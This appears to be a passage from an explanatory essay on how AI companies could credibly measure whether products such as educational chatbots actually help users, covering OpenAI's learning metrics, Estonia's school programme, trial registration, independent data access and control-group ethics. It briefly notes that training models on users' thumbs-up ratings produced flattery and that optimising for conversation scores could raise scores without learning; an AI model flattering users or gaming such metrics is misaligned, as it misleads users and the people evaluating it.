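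That is a sensible aim, but the grades for chats can't show whether students benefit from having the chatbot, because a control group without ChatGPT has no chats to grade. Comparing the two groups would require the standard tests and exam scores. The chat grades would be process outcomes that might help explain the result.

OpenAI also plans to use these measurements to improve its models. If it trains a model to produce conversations that score well, the scores may rise without students learning more, just as training on users' thumbs-up ratings produced flattery. The safest check is an exam that students take unassisted and that OpenAI neither writes nor trains on. When the suite came out, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* said that the suite signals accountability, but that educators still had no published long-term results.

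OpenAI accepts much of this in principle. Its newsletter *A consequential moment for AI and education* calls the findings on AI and learning "early and mixed". A Korean summary by Park, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), reports that in November the company told governments that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommended independent evaluation that a supplier cannot refuse. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) had promoted ChatGPT by citing up to 70 million learning conversations a week.

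Estonia is expanding the programme before the results arrive. The programme reached vocational schools in September 2026 (*Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, 2026). Younger pupils don't have the app yet, and the programme's chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee that it was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools (*Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*, Irish Examiner). An independent risk analysis that the foundation commissioned called for regular checks of the programme's effect on learning, teachers' work and equality (*Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses*, Õpetajate Leht, 2026).

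### Safety reports and missing benefits

When AI companies release a major model, they usually publish a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested it. System cards mostly cover what could go wrong. In an account for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that outside testers such as METR and Apollo provide extra validation for "key risks", and that it reports their findings in its system cards. The companies' safety frameworks likewise set thresholds for severe harm, such as help with making biological weapons, but don't require evidence that ordinary users are better off.

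AI companies know how to run trials that compare people with and without a model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The claim that a model helps pupils or patients rests on benchmarks and usage data rather than on trials of this kind.

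Companies have good reason to test for dangerous capabilities first, because a model that helps someone cause a pandemic could do more damage than a useless tutor. A company also can't finish a year-long trial before every release. But it could publish a yearly report on the benefits of the products it advertises for education, health or work, and say where it has no evidence.

### Rules that would make company trials more credible

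The simplest proposal is registration, which means researchers publish the design, main outcome and planned analysis before they collect data. Others can then notice if a trial goes unreported or its main outcome changes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American heart trials in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register the main outcome in advance. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because other things changed over those decades, including the quality of the treatments that new drugs were compared with.

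AI companies run too many A/B tests to register each one, but they could register every trial they might use to support a public claim. To protect product plans, they could file the details under seal with a date stamp and make them public after release.

Registering a trial doesn't help if the company chooses a poor outcome to measure. Testing many outcomes is also a problem, because a useless product tested on ten independent outcomes has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) of looking significantly beneficial on at least one. For a tutoring app, teachers and examiners could choose one test taken without AI help as the main outcome and decide how large a gain would matter. For a companion chatbot, users and clinicians could choose a measure of loneliness and decide how large a reduction would matter. The company would still advise on what its product can plausibly change.

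Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for AI trials and a scale of openness. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At the next, they share their data and code, and at the one after that, an independent party verifies that the code runs and reproduces the reported results. At the top, other researchers repeat the analysis, try alternative methods or run a new trial. A company can't just publish private chats, but it could let outside analysts run their code on its servers and take away only the results.

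In the guidelines, Kelly and colleagues also ask for a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims. A trial then needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. They allow a looser threshold for very large registered trials, and admit that their demands may be hard for small teams to meet. They haven't yet tested whether following the guidelines makes research better. Strict standards could leave this research to the companies, which can most easily afford to meet them.

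Standing trial teams could reduce that risk. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a GovAI post based on a trial of whether AI helps people do laboratory biology, found that the main barrier to more trials was a lack of talent, especially people who are excellent at running operations, rather than a lack of money. It recommends dedicated teams and a regular series of trials, ideally one every six months, because rigorous long studies don't fit companies' release schedules. A team that has already recruited schools and written its tests could start on a new model much faster than a new team could.

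The post also advises companies to think in advance about which results would trigger new safeguards. Companies could also plan how to respond to results about benefits. For example, a company might commit to stop advertising a tutor as a learning aid if a year-long trial rules out a gain above 0.05 SD.

Independent teams also need access to data. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A similar right for AI products would make it harder for companies to hide patterns in their logs. But researchers with access to logs still couldn't randomize, so they would have to compare people who chose to use the product differently. A law could also require large providers to run a few holdouts a year that an outside body designs, with users' consent when the risk is high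 enough to require it.

### Cost, delay and fairness to the control group

A large provider can easily afford the holdout described earlier, but finding out how people fare outside the product costs more. Paying 10,000 people $20 for each of three surveys would cost $600,000, and following up with those who stop answering would add to the cost. A small company might reasonably rely on a trial that several firms fund together. If the money goes into a common fund and an independent body chooses the researchers, no firm can reward a team for a favorable result.

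Requiring a trial before every release would be a mistake. If a new model diagnoses illness better than the old one, delaying it a year for a trial harms patients, and by then the company may have an even better model. Companies can instead release a product gradually and measure its effects as they go. A longer delay makes sense where mistakes are hard to undo, as with a companion chatbot for young children.

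Fairness to the control group depends on how much researchers already know. Medical ethicists use the term *equipoise* for uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. While it lasts, nobody in the trial gets a treatment that experts believe is worse. Most claims about AI and learning easily meet this condition because the results so far conflict. But it would be wrong to randomly switch off a feature that already reliably directs suicidal users to help. Researchers should also agree in advance on when to stop a trial early, and let outsiders review the interim results so that the company doesn't make that decision alone.

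Schools can also promise the AI to everyone and draw lots for who starts first, as in the trial across 19 universities. Pupils who wait a term may miss out on some benefit, but nobody knows beforehand whether the AI will help. In Turkey, pupils without the plain chatbot did better in the exam than those with it.
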